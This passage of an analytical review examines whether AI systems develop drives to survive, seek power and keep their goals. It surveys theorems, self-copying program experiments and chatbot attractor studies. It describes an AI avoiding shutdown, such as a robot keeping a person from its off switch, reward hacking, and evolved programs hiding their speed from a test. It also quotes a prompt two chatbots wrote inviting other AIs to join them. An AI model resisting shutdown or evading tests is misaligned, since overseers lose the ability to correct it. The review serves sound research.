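When someone switches off node A in the three-node network, it comes back on one step later. A chess robot that turned itself back on might look much the same from outside. The reference page *Instrumental convergence* suggests distinguishing the two by what the system expects. The robot turns itself back on because it expects to win more games that way, but the network has no expectations.

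One way to tell the network and the robot apart is to hold A off permanently. The network then stays at 011, while a robot that needed A might bypass the broken part, build a replacement or persuade someone to repair it. Another is to change what the robot wants. If shutting down and letting a better player take over would win more games, a robot that valued survival only as a means would stop protecting itself. The network would keep returning to 111 whatever anyone wanted it for.

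A thirsty animal falls somewhere between the two. It has a drive to drink, and if one water hole is dry it will try another, but it isn't following a plan to survive. It doesn't need to know that water keeps it alive, and it will drink even if doing so serves none of its other aims.

The distinction also affects how people could stop a system. A stable pattern withstands only disturbances of certain kinds and sizes and does not prepare for the next one, whereas a system that pursues survival as a means to other goals might notice that someone was planning to switch it off and act first. Researchers could check for this difference in self-copying programs, or in the subjects to which conversations between chatbots tend to return. If a pattern returns after small disturbances but disappears once its usual way of returning is blocked, there is no need to suppose that anything was trying to preserve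 it.

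## How far arguments about optimal agents reach

Real systems are usually not optimal, though planning and selection can both seem to lead to optimal systems. Omohundro's chess robot takes whichever actions will win it the most games, and the theorem by Turner and colleagues covers only optimal policies. Arguments from selection often assume that competition will eventually produce the variant best at surviving and spreading. Even for an ideal agent, it is unclear how much we could predict without knowing its goals.

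### An agent with random desires

Gallow imagines a perfectly rational superintelligence called Sia and supposes that we know nothing about its desires. Gallow represents how much Sia likes each possible outcome with a random number, subject to three conditions. Every number has the same expected value. Each number is as likely to fall a given amount above that value as below it. And knowing how much Sia likes some outcomes doesn't help us predict how much it likes the others.

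In a one-off decision between any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one, because for every set of desories it might have, a set with all the preferences reversed is equally likely. For each version of Sia that prefers survival to destruction, for example, there is another that prefers destruction. Gallow concludes that we should not think Sia more likely than not to promote its own survival, improve itself, develop technology or acquire resources.

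When there are three or more acts, Sia is more likely to choose some than others. An act's expected utility is a weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes, so if an act could have many outcomes, their high and low values tend to cancel out. An act with one certain outcome is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst option. If the values follow a normal distribution, Sia has a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. In Gallow's illustration, the probabilities of choosing three such acts are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. This bias doesn't clearly favour survival, because a new and disruptive agent might make the future less predictable by staying alive.

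Sia also has a bias towards acts that lead to more choices. Suppose it can take a prize today, which ends the game, or wait and choose from four other prizes tomorrow. If the values of all five come from the same distribution, today's prize is the best only one time in five, so Sia waits with a probability of 80 per cent. Pairing each desire with its opposite does not cancel this bias, because someone who loves paperclips and someone who hates them would both benefit from being able to decide how many there are.

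In the earlier example, three quarters of goals favour avoiding shutdown for the same reason, since shutdown leads to one end state and continuing allows a choice of three. Gallow's even odds are compatible with that result because they apply to one-off decisions, and an agent that survives usually has more decisions to make.

But keeping choices open can mean risking death. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With a limit of ten rounds, Sia has eleven possible plans, because it can take the safe option in any one of the rounds or never take it. Ten of these plans begin with roulette, so if Sia were equally likely to adopt any of the eleven, it would probably start by risking its life.

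Plans that involve more roulette also leave more to chance, which counts against them. A reader of an early draft, *Instrumental convergence*, raised another case in which these two biases conflict, and Gallow had no idea which would be stronger. The roulette example also works only if the safe option ends the game. Where survival brings further choices and shutdown ends them, the bias still favours survival.

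The third bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires gives it two possible results to choose from, and changing them gives it one. If the values of these three results come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times out of three, even if Sia also cares whether its desires change.

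In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the general principle that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that dropping a goal doesn't make an agent fail to pursue any goal it still has. Gallow's calculation concerns an earlier moment, when Sia still has its old desires and is deciding whether to let them change.

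It is unrealistic to assume that Sia's desires for different outcomes are unrelated. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one. Gallow asks critics of this assumption which distribution of desires they would use instead. In one-off decisions, the odds would stay even as long as opposite desires were equally likely. But developers try to build systems that complete tasks, and have little reason to build ones that want their tasks to fail.

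### Four ways to have more power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney asks whether an agent with random final goals would tend to choose power. The agent's options lead to different sets of lotteries. A lottery here is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Roughly, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney makes this precise in four ways:

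| Sense of power | When option A gives more power than option B | Is the agent more likely to choose A? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B does, and at least one more | Yes |
| Interiority | A offers every lottery that B does, and every slight variation on each | Yes, with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A would include everything in B, and more, if we swapped some outcomes' labels | Not always, but it is at least as likely to choose A |
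| Permuted interiority | A would satisfy interiority if we swapped some outcomes' labels | Yes |

Survival roughly fits the first definition. A dead agent does nothing, and a living agent could choose to do nothing too, so survival seems to offer the one lottery that death offers, along with many others. This assumes that an idle agent affects the world in the same way as a dead one, which may be false if, say, people react to its continued presence or it uses electricity that they need.

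Gallow's approach makes the first two definitions even harder to satisfy. In the decisions Gallow thinks most realistic, the description of an outcome includes how the agent reached it. Being idle and being dead then lead to different outcomes, so neither option can include the other.

These definitions imply that an agent with any preference about the outcome will accept some risk to reach a position with more power, in the sense of interiority, provided the risk is small enough. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the definitions often can't rank the options by power.

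Tarsney proves that if we know almost nothing about the agent's goals, no ranking of every possible situation can avoid this problem. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and gives each of the other nine a probability of 1/9. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4 and gives each of the other nine a probability of 1/12.

An agent that is easy to please might value nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It prefers the first option, which lets it rule out the bad outcome and gives an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It prefers the second option, which gives an expected utility of 1/4 instead of 1/9. No single ranking of the two options by power would predict both agents' choices.

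Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but concludes that the claim may not help much with predictions. It is more useful when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation offers higher expected utility, whatever the agent's goals, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. But in a world of many competing agents, seeking power might be risky and rule out things an agent wants, such as a quiet life.

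An agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. Suppose a group of friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with any toppings another suggested. Each then has absolute power over the toppings. One person's power would reduce another's only if they wanted different things and refused to give way.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

Turner and colleagues are cautious about applying their theorem to real AI. They point out that learned policies are rarely optimal, that agents often cannot observe everything relevant, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, although the researchers expect the main conclusions to generalise.

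Even an optimal agent won't always seek power as they define it. In one of their examples, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going north-east to one with a power of 2/3. Yet going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions drawn at random and is a detour for the rest.

An agent may also be unable to use options that exist in principle. Some choice of numbers would win the lottery, but it would be odd to say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with three end states on the right and two on the left. Reaching two of the three on the right requires finding particular actions among an astronomically large number. An agent that hasn't found those actions has more usable options on the left.

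Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that the agent is optimal in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They require only that the agent be retargetable, meaning that a change to some setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If enough such changes would redirect it towards the larger of the two sets, most settings make it favour that set.

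The earlier example with one shutdown state, three other end states, and rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 shows this. Suppose the agent makes mistakes, and chooses each end state with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward. It then picks the state worth 4 about 64 per cent of the time. The agent is more likely than not to shut down only when shutdown is worth 4, which is true in six of the 24 ways to assign the rewards.

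A less ambitious agent might choose at random between the states worth at least 3. In half of the arrangements it never shuts down, and in the other half it shuts down with a probability of 50 per cent. Neither agent is optimal, but both tend to avoid shutdown. The theorem would not apply to an agent that shut down on request regardless of its reward function, because that agent would not be retargetable in the required way.

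In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider the effect of training. They assume that training gives an agent a goal chosen at random from those consistent with the rewards it received. The agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or avoid doing so. Under some further simplifying assumptions, they prove that it will probably avoid shutdown.

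The proof relies on training leaving some of the agent's values open. If the agent never reached any of the four end states during training, its rewards would be consistent with all 24 arrangements, and 18 of them would favour avoiding shutdown. But if training had taught it that shutdown was worth 4, only six arrangements would remain, and all six favour shutdown. The result depends on what training covers and on whether the agent's values in new situations resemble a random choice.

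### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad argues that neither the theorems nor the usual informal arguments show that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue something, such as power, so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. A forecast of catastrophe requires this claim. Most people want money and some influence, but very few want to rule the world.

People often argue informally that developers will probably build AI systems with the wrong goals, and that such systems will seek power over people. Thorstad replies that a goal can be wrong without being dangerous. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned in this sense. The argument requires an AI that cares far too little about whether it disempowers people, or cares so much about something else that it outweighs this concern.

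Many AI systems have learned the wrong goal. One agent, whose reward depended on how few dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to collect keys as well as open chests with them, and in places with plenty of keys it gathered keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue, but notes that many of the examples involve very simple systems. A language model has learned from text about almost every area of human life and can explain why these strategies are mistaken. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone cancer to speed up its search for a cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

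That is good evidence that the model could identify the plan as wrong, but weaker evidence about how an agent would act during a long task, since people who can explain why cheating is wrong sometimes still cheat.

Thorstad has three objections to the theorem on optimal policies, and expects many of his remarks to apply to its extensions. The first is that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, whereas the forecast of catastrophe concerns disempowering humanity. An agent could want to stay in operation to save whales. This is a serious gap in an argument for catastrophe, but it matters less to the question of what causes the drives, because a standing tendency to avoid shutdown would itself be one of those drives.

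The second objection is that the results depend on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If there were 99 end states in Dreamland and three outside it, the same counting argument would imply that entering Dreamland is optimal for about 97 per cent of goals. Developers could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If this seems absurd because an intelligent agent would see little difference between counting 50 sheep and counting 51, then we cannot predict what it will do from the number of states alone.

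A defender can answer that many more goals depend on whether a working agent cures a disease, builds a bridge or writes a novel than on how many sheep it counts. This is reasonable, but it requires assumptions about which goals AI systems are likely to have.

Thorstad's third objection is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about how it will behave. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would produce a robber, but that does not show that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more arrangements that favour a crime without making the person any more likely to commit one. Likewise, an AI that can learn about morality and is reasonably well trained need not be lucky to prefer shutdown to harming people.

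Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this by excluding goals that do not fit the training rewards, but Thorstad's objection still applies to the goals that remain. In training, a system may learn a general rule, such as obeying requests to stop, and then apply it in new situations. It might also learn to finish its task whatever happens. Finding out which rule a given system had learned would require experiments.

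### Too many paths to search

Heylighen bases his case against Omohundro and Bostrom on the frame problem, which arises because a planner might have to examine a huge number of sequences of events. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn. Over 60 turns, there are 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^2000 possible 500-word answers.

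The real world has no fixed list of possible actions. An AI trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider countless problems, such as rust, termites, floods, software bugs and nesting birds. Its solutions could also create new problems. Replacing wood with metal would protect the factory from termites but expose it to rust.

This is a good argument against a machine that calculates the best possible plan for the whole future. But a system doesn't need the best plan to find a useful one. Chess programs beat the best human players without searching every sequence of moves. Heylighen himself explains that people and machines avoid the problem by using heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out a few promising options. Language models do something similar by concentrating on plausible next steps.

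A planner with modest computing power could notice that shutdown would block its task. Suppose a delivery robot plans 20 steps ahead and can choose among 30 actions at each step, which gives about 3.5 × 10^29 possible plans. The robot has to simulate only its current plan to discover that someone will switch it off at step 5, before it makes the delivery.

It could then look for a way round the problem by changing one of its first five actions, which gives at most 150 plans to check, or about 3,000 simulated steps. If the robot's model of the world included the fact that closing a door would keep the person away from the switch, this short search would find that solution. The robot would not need to know about every other possible obstacle or have a plan for taking over the world.

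Heylighen also expects the values that language models absorb from text to rule out monstrous plans at each step. Those values might stop a model from turning people into paperclips, but it is less clear that they would stop it from working around an interruption, since people often write about getting past obstacles to finish a job. The frame problem limits how thoroughly a system can plan, but doesn't prevent it from finding a simple reason to keep running.

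### Whether selection produces the best type

Biologists have had a similar dispute about whether evolution produces optimal organisms. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) criticised what they called the adaptationist programme. They argued that many biologists divided an organism into separate traits, assumed that selection had made each one as good as possible for some purpose, and invented a new explanation whenever one failed.

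The spandrels in the title are the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that hold up the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Any dome set on rounded arches creates such spaces, but artists filled these with mosaics that fit so well that the spaces might seem to exist for the pictures. Gould and Lewontin argue that some biological traits are likewise by-products of other traits. Chance, or limits on how an organism can develop, may explain still others.

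Resistance to shutdown in AI could also be a by-product of another trait, as in the earlier example of customers who choose systems only for their capability.

John Maynard Smith had defended optimality models a year earlier in *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978). He argued that biologists who use them assume that selection has improved a trait, propose what it maximises and what limits it, and test the resulting prediction rather than whether organisms are optimal. For example, a male dung fly fertilises more eggs by mating for longer, but each extra minute adds less and delays its search for another female. Geoffrey Parker's model predicted that mating should last about 41 minutes, but the flies took about 36. Biologists may respond to a gap like this by looking for a drawback that they left out of the model.

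This defence supports optimality models of AI when researchers can specify what the training or selection process rewards and can compare the predictions with the system's behaviour. It gives less support to predictions based on random goals, because these don't start from a specific account of what the system maximises.

Selection does not always make the fittest type universal, even when no other force is acting. Suppose a gene has two versions, *A* and *a*, and each individual inherits one copy of the gene from each parent. Fitness is 0.9 for individuals with two copies of *A*, 1 for those with one of each, and 0.2 for those with two copies of *a*. The sickle-cell gene follows a similar pattern in places with malaria, because one copy gives some protection against malaria while two copies cause a serious disease.

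Let *q* be the share of gene copies that are *a*. If individuals mate at random, the average fitness associated with each version is:

*A*: 0.9 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q*

*a*: 1 × (1 − *q*) + 0.2 × *q*

When *a* is rare, almost every copy of it is paired with an *A*, so it does well and spreads. As it becomes more common, more individuals inherit two copies and do badly. The two alleles have the same average fitness when *q* is 1/9, or about 0.11, and selection then stops changing the frequency. At that point about 79 per cent of newborns have two copies of *A*, 20 per cent have one of each, and 1 per cent have two copies of *a*. The population's mean fitness is about 0.91, compared with 1 for the best type.

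Selection cannot make the best type universal, because not all of that type's offspring share it. If every member of a population had one copy of *A* and one of *a*, on average only half their offspring would too. A quarter would have two copies of *A*, and a quarter would have two copies of *a*. The offspring's mean fitness would be only about 0.78.

Exact copying avoids this problem because every copy of an AI model has the same parameters as the original. But if a model were unusually good at staying in operation because of a particular combination of parameters, merging it with another model could cause a similar problem by breaking up that combination. Whether selection would make such a model common therefore depends on how developers, or the systems themselves, produce the next generation.

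## Whether self-copying and stable patterns appear without selection

Selection requires something that already copies itself or is copied by something else, so the first copier needs another explanation. Kauffman's networks settle into order without copying anything, but that order doesn't help them last. The case for self-organisation would be stronger if a system that started without copiers produced one through the interactions of its parts.

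### A soup of random programs

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) looked for self-copying without selection in a "soup" of 131,072 computer programs. Each program is a string of 64 bytes, initially random. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions in the team's language, which they adapted from Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language. The instructions move two pointers, increase or decrease a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and mark the start and end of a loop. Programs have no separate memory, so a program usually changes its own code when it runs.

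In each round, the computer pairs the programs at random. It joins each pair into one 128-byte program, runs it for a limited number of steps, splits it back into two halves and returns both to the soup. It also changes a small fraction of bytes at random. Nothing scores the programs, and their number stays the same.

In some runs, a program eventually appeared that copied itself over whatever program it was paired with. One example is a short loop that copies a byte to the other half and moves both pointers along. The team detected these takeovers by compressing the whole soup, because many copies of one program compress much better than random bytes. A takeover happened within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs.

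To test whether copiers were present from the start, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues did 1,000 runs of only 128 rounds, and copiers took over in just three. When they added one hand-written copier at the start, copiers took over in 22 per cent of runs. This shows that 128 rounds can be long enough for a takeover, and suggests that the starting programs rarely included a working copier. Random mutation was not essential, because copiers also took over in about half of the long runs with no mutation and a fixed schedule of pairings, where nothing random happened after the start. The researchers concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

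### How hard the first copier is to find

These experiments measured when copiers took over, which may be long after they first appeared. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), two of whom worked on the earlier experiments, developed a test for individual copiers in *BFF*. They run a program next to random bytes, then run what it wrote there next to fresh random bytes, and continue for five generations. They do this in several parallel lines of descent and count the program as a copier if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are reliably preserved.

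In the paired soup, the first copier appeared after an average of 2.5 million interactions. Each interaction can change two programs, so this is equivalent to testing 5 million programs. Drawing completely random programs without any interactions took an average of 29 million programs to find a copier, about six times as many.

That is still surprisingly few. A particular sequence of four bytes appears at a particular place in only about one in 4.3 billion random programs. But a working copy loop can be as short as four bytes in the version of the language that Knierim and colleagues mainly used, it could sit in many places, and more than one sequence may work.

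The team next changed how often each byte value came up. One mix matched the bytes that the paired soup wrote shortly before a takeover. Another gave each byte an even chance of being an instruction. A third added the value 64 to the instruction group, because a program can copy itself exactly if its pointers start 64 places apart. With this last mix, the team found the first copier after only about 94,000 programs.

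Drawing a whole new program each time changes far more than an interaction does, so the team also tried changing each byte with a small probability and testing the program again after every step. The table shows the average number of programs tested per copier found. For comparison, the figure for the paired soup is 5 million.

| Chance of changing each byte | All values equally likely | Soup's own mix | Half instructions | Half instructions or 64 |
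|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a new program each time) | 29 million | 1.7 million | 450,000 | 94,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 200 million | 10 million | 2.1 million | 520,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 440 million | 19 million | 4.1 million | 990,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 950 million | 35 million | 7.9 million | 1.9 million |

Low mutation rates are slower partly because they lead to repeated tests. At a rate of 1 in 100, more than half of 64-byte programs go through a step unchanged, so the computer tests the same program again.

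Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to find copiers. Their figures support this only if the random process draws byte values from a favourable mix. In their main version of the soup, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 50 bytes change per interaction before a takeover. At those rates, random change is 40 to 90 times slower than the soup when all values are equally likely, and two to four times slower when it draws from the soup's own mix. The two mixes that were faster than the soup came from people who knew that a copier needs instructions and, for the second mix, how far apart its pointers should be.

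Interaction may therefore help by making useful bytes more common, although a copier may already have been spreading when the team recorded the mix of bytes in the soup. Either way, a first copier can arise by chance, without ancestors that selection favoured for copying, and can do so sooner if the bytes it needs are common.

### What happens after the first copier

A lone copier is fragile because about half the time it is the second program in its pair, and the first program may overwrite it before it can run. It does nothing to avoid this. Most of the hand-written copiers in the 2024 experiment had not taken over by the end of the run.

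A copier that gets established can spread quickly. If the number of copies doubles each round, one copy becomes 65,536, half the soup, in 16 rounds. Since the soup has a fixed number of places, every new copy replaces another program.

The soup now meets Lewontin's three conditions, so this is selection even though nobody wrote a fitness function. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues refer to "implicit competition for scarce resources", such as space and running time. In one run they traced in detail, the first copier could not handle zeros, which end loops in this language. Zeros then spread through the soup, and a new family of copiers eventually took over.

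Knierim and colleagues separated the appearance of copiers from their spread by limiting how programs could build longer sequences. The computer cancelled any interaction that joined copied pieces beyond a set level of complexity, and restored both programs. Copiers no longer took over, but they still appeared, only somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits. Even when the team blocked all copying, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one, a program capable of copying itself appeared within 50 million rounds in 40 per cent of runs.

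Random change to isolated programs can't produce a takeover, because a copier has no other program to write on. Self-organisation may therefore help produce the first copier in the soup, particularly in the runs where nothing random happened after the start. But that copier is only one of 131,072 programs, and selection explains why the soup later fills with programs like it.

Selection may begin even earlier in a version of Forth, another language the team tried. In that language, a single byte can copy itself onto the first byte of the other program, and programs that copy themselves whole build on this. Variants of that byte could therefore have been competing before any whole program copied itself. Almost every run had a takeover within 1,000 rounds.

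### Systems where copiers don't appear

A self-copying program is not guaranteed to arise. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and uses the result to determine which instruction runs next. The shortest copier they could write in it was 60 bytes long, so they designed a variant that allowed a 25-byte copier. No copier arose in either language, even after billions of program runs. When they put a hand-written copier into the soup, it often took over quickly.

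The copier's length probably explains much of this. If a copier needed exactly those 25 bytes in one particular place, about one random program in 10^60 would have them. Other copiers may exist, so the true odds could be much better, but they were evidently too low for one to appear in these experiments.

Some systems can carry out any computation but can't support active patterns that keep copying themselves. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) constructed one in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*. It is a row of cells in which small machines move about, reading and writing symbols. Each machine marks the cells it visits and stops for good if it reaches a cell that another has marked. A single machine can carry out any computation, given enough room, but machines can't pass information to one another. They proved that no active pattern in this system can keep multiplying.

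Some older experiments built copying into the rules. In 1953, Nils Aall Barricelli placed numbers in a row of cells and had each one copy itself to a cell as many places away as its value. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) repeated this work in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*. Groups of numbers formed patterns that reproduced together, and Barricelli found some that repaired themselves after damage. Nobody designed these patterns, but every number could copy itself from the beginning, so they don't show that such order came before selection.

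### Chatbots left to talk to each other

Stable patterns also appear in conversations between chatbots, without any population of copies. The best-known case is in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), the AI company Anthropic's report on testing the model. Anthropic connected two instances of the model, gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom", and analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

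Between 90 and 100 per cent of the conversations soon turned to consciousness or the models' own existence. They then moved to effusive thanks, and most ended on themes of cosmic unity, often using Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role.

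Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains this as a slight bias that grows because each model builds on what the other has just written, so neither has to aim at bliss. If every message were 10 per cent more spiritual than the one before, the thirtieth reply would be about 17 times as spiritual as the opening message. A user would normally interrupt this by changing the subject.

Other models settle into other patterns. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a study from February 2026, pairs of GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and procedures. When the researcher asked them to talk about climbing, they ended up repeating that gym grades are local. The final version of the model OLMo had no single pattern, but at one earlier stage of its training, all five conversations got stuck alternating between the same messages, much as Kauffman's small network alternated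 between two states.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, measured stable patterns in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar replies would have similar numbers. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies usually fell in a region separate from those of other models. The regions persisted when the researchers repeated some debates or removed the instructions to argue for or against.

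When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24 per cent closer together than when each debated itself. One model often moved further than the other. Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way towards its partners' usual replies, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way. Claude Haiku also made its partners comment more on the conversation itself. It "resisted" change only in a figurative sense, because the measurements cover the style and content of its replies and do not show any attempt to protect a goal.

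Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports 200 further conversations for each of several models. The bliss pattern appeared in 32 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none of those of models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Most conversations between copies of Opus 4.6 ended in exchanges of single emoji.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, did find bliss in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models from other companies. The other three models they tested mostly didn't reach it. The disagreement with Anthropic may be partly about definitions. Anthropic describes long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had an AI judge sort the conversations into six phases, and counted both spiritual convergence and a later phase of compressed symbols as bliss.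 The prompts also differed.

### Whether the conversations preserve themselves

When Anthropic let the Opus 4 models end their conversations at any point, they did so after about seven turns, usually before reaching the spiritual stage. They could have continued, which suggests that conversations don't keep returning to this subject because the models have a drive to stay in that state or to keep talking.

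Claude Mythos Preview is an even clearer case. In 55 per cent of its conversations, the two copies ended up discussing, coherently but in circles, why they couldn't finish. They repeatedly said goodbye, but the experiment kept the conversation going by prompting them for another reply. Anthropic also noticed that models sometimes invented a small task to work on together but dropped it within a few turns, and describes a "lack of directedness" when they aren't given an objective. These observations don't show what the same models would do during a long task, when being shut down would stop them from achieving an objective.

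GPT-5.2's habit of designing systems is harder to dismiss, because it persisted despite instructions against it. The researcher told the models to talk naturally and not to create frameworks, protocols or decision trees, but by turn 22 they had produced a set of branching choices. When the researcher gave the same instructions and also asked them to talk about climbing, the models stayed on the subject in all three runs, though they discussed it in very technical detail.

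This behaviour looks more like a strong habit than a goal. The models went back to a familiar kind of writing, but showed no sign of anticipating a threat to it or trying to stop anyone from changing them. A reader of *models have some pretty funny attractor states* compares such behaviour to eating every crisp in a bowl despite being full. Each step follows from the last, even if the person wouldn't choose the result on reflection.

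One conversation in the same study came closer to self-copying. A Claude Sonnet model and Grok made up a colour called "synchroil" and wrote a prompt asking any AI that read it to join their ritual. The conversation included no other models, so none passed the prompt on. The text would have been under selection if other models had passed it on with small changes and some versions had spread more than others. Sonnet soon pointed out that the two were repeating themselves and suggested stopping, and they did after a few more symbols.

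## What selection has produced in experiments

Once copiers had taken over the soup of random programs, selection determined which kinds of program filled it. Many other experiments start with something that can already copy itself, or have a computer do the copying. These experiments are evidence about whether selection tends to produce the drives or only what the environment happens to reward.

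### Parasites in Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) filled the memory of a virtual computer called Tierra with the descendants of a single 80-instruction program that did nothing except copy itself. Random errors introduced variation. Tierra did not score the programs on any task. Whenever the memory was about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, mostly the oldest and those that had made the most errors.

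One mutation changed a single bit in the marker at the start of the ancestor's copying code. The altered marker matched the one at the end of the program, so the mutant measured its own length as 45 instructions and produced offspring without the copying code. These offspring could not reproduce by themselves, but they could use their neighbours' copying code because Tierra let programs run, though not overwrite, one another's code. According to Ray (1996), these *parasites* could reproduce almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only about half as much to copy.

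Some hosts then became resistant, and some parasites overcame the resistance. Hyper-parasites appeared later. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code did not return control to the parasite, so the parasite's processor kept making copies of the hyper-parasite instead, and the parasites died out. The hyper-parasites gave rise to programs that could reproduce only in groups, and cheats eventually invaded these groups.

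The hyper-parasites took processor time from other programs, although they couldn't plan and nobody had rewarded them for it. This supports the claim by Müller and colleagues that open selection produces selfishness, at least with resources. But the behavior was much narrower than a drive to acquire resources, because it worked only on a parasite that happened to run the hyper-parasite's code. The parasites had lost the ability to reproduce alone, and their advantage was faster copying, not longer life.

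### Organisms that played dead

Avida is a later system in which self-copying programs compete for space on a grid. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, tried to stop the programs from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, Avida paused and measured how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment. It then deleted any mutant that reproduced faster than its parent.

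Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the programs had evolved to stop reproducing when they received the test environment's inputs, which were always the same. He changed the test so that its inputs varied as they did in the main environment. Certain tasks sped up reproduction, and the programs then evolved to perform these tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction in the main environment and deleting any program that reproduced faster than its ancestors.

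Avida's programs had no reasons for what they did, yet selection produced behaviour that hid their speed during the test. That weakens Boudry and Friederich's objection that an AI would already have to be selfish to feign docility. The result depended on programs copying themselves for many generations under a test with a loophole. It also shows that people can close such a loophole once they notice it, and Ofria noticed because he was measuring the trait he wanted to suppress.

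Selection in Avida has also produced self-destruction rather than self-preservation. *Suicidal selection* (Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria, 2019) let programs evolve an instruction that gave them a 5 per cent chance of destroying themselves each time it ran. The ancestor lacked this instruction, so it could appear only by mutation. If a program died this way, its nearby relatives had offspring that ran five times as fast. A relative was any program that differed from it in at most three of its 100 instructions.

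After about 2,000 generations, 12.52 per cent of programs used the instruction, compared with 0.09 per cent in a control where death did not help relatives. A second version of the instruction instead slowed down the offspring of nearby non-relatives, and 7.11 per cent of programs used it.

Nobody chose which of these programs to copy, so the result counts against the claim that open selection always leads individuals to protect themselves. The self-destruct instruction spread because relatives were likely to carry it too. This fits Bostrom's remark that the survival of a particular copy may matter little to software that can copy itself. But the researchers built in a very large benefit, and in some runs of the first version self-destruction didn't evolve at all. The experiment shows that selection can favour self-destruction, but not how often it would do so elsewhere.

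### When survival is the reward

In the programming game Core War, programs called warriors share a computer's memory, and each tries to crash the others and be the last one running. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and mutate warriors. In each round, they evolved a new warrior to beat all the previous winners.

A typical warrior evolved against a single opponent beat only about 28 per cent of 294 human-written warriors. Over many rounds, the warriors became better at beating opponents they had never faced. Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, which Kumar and colleagues compare with the independent evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

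Omohundro and Bostrom predict that systems with different goals will converge on the same drives, but every run described here rewarded the same thing. An equivalent test of selection would reward different populations for different things and check whether they developed the same drives.

### Two markets for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) compared two populations of language-model agents under different rewards. Each population had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried to solve the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

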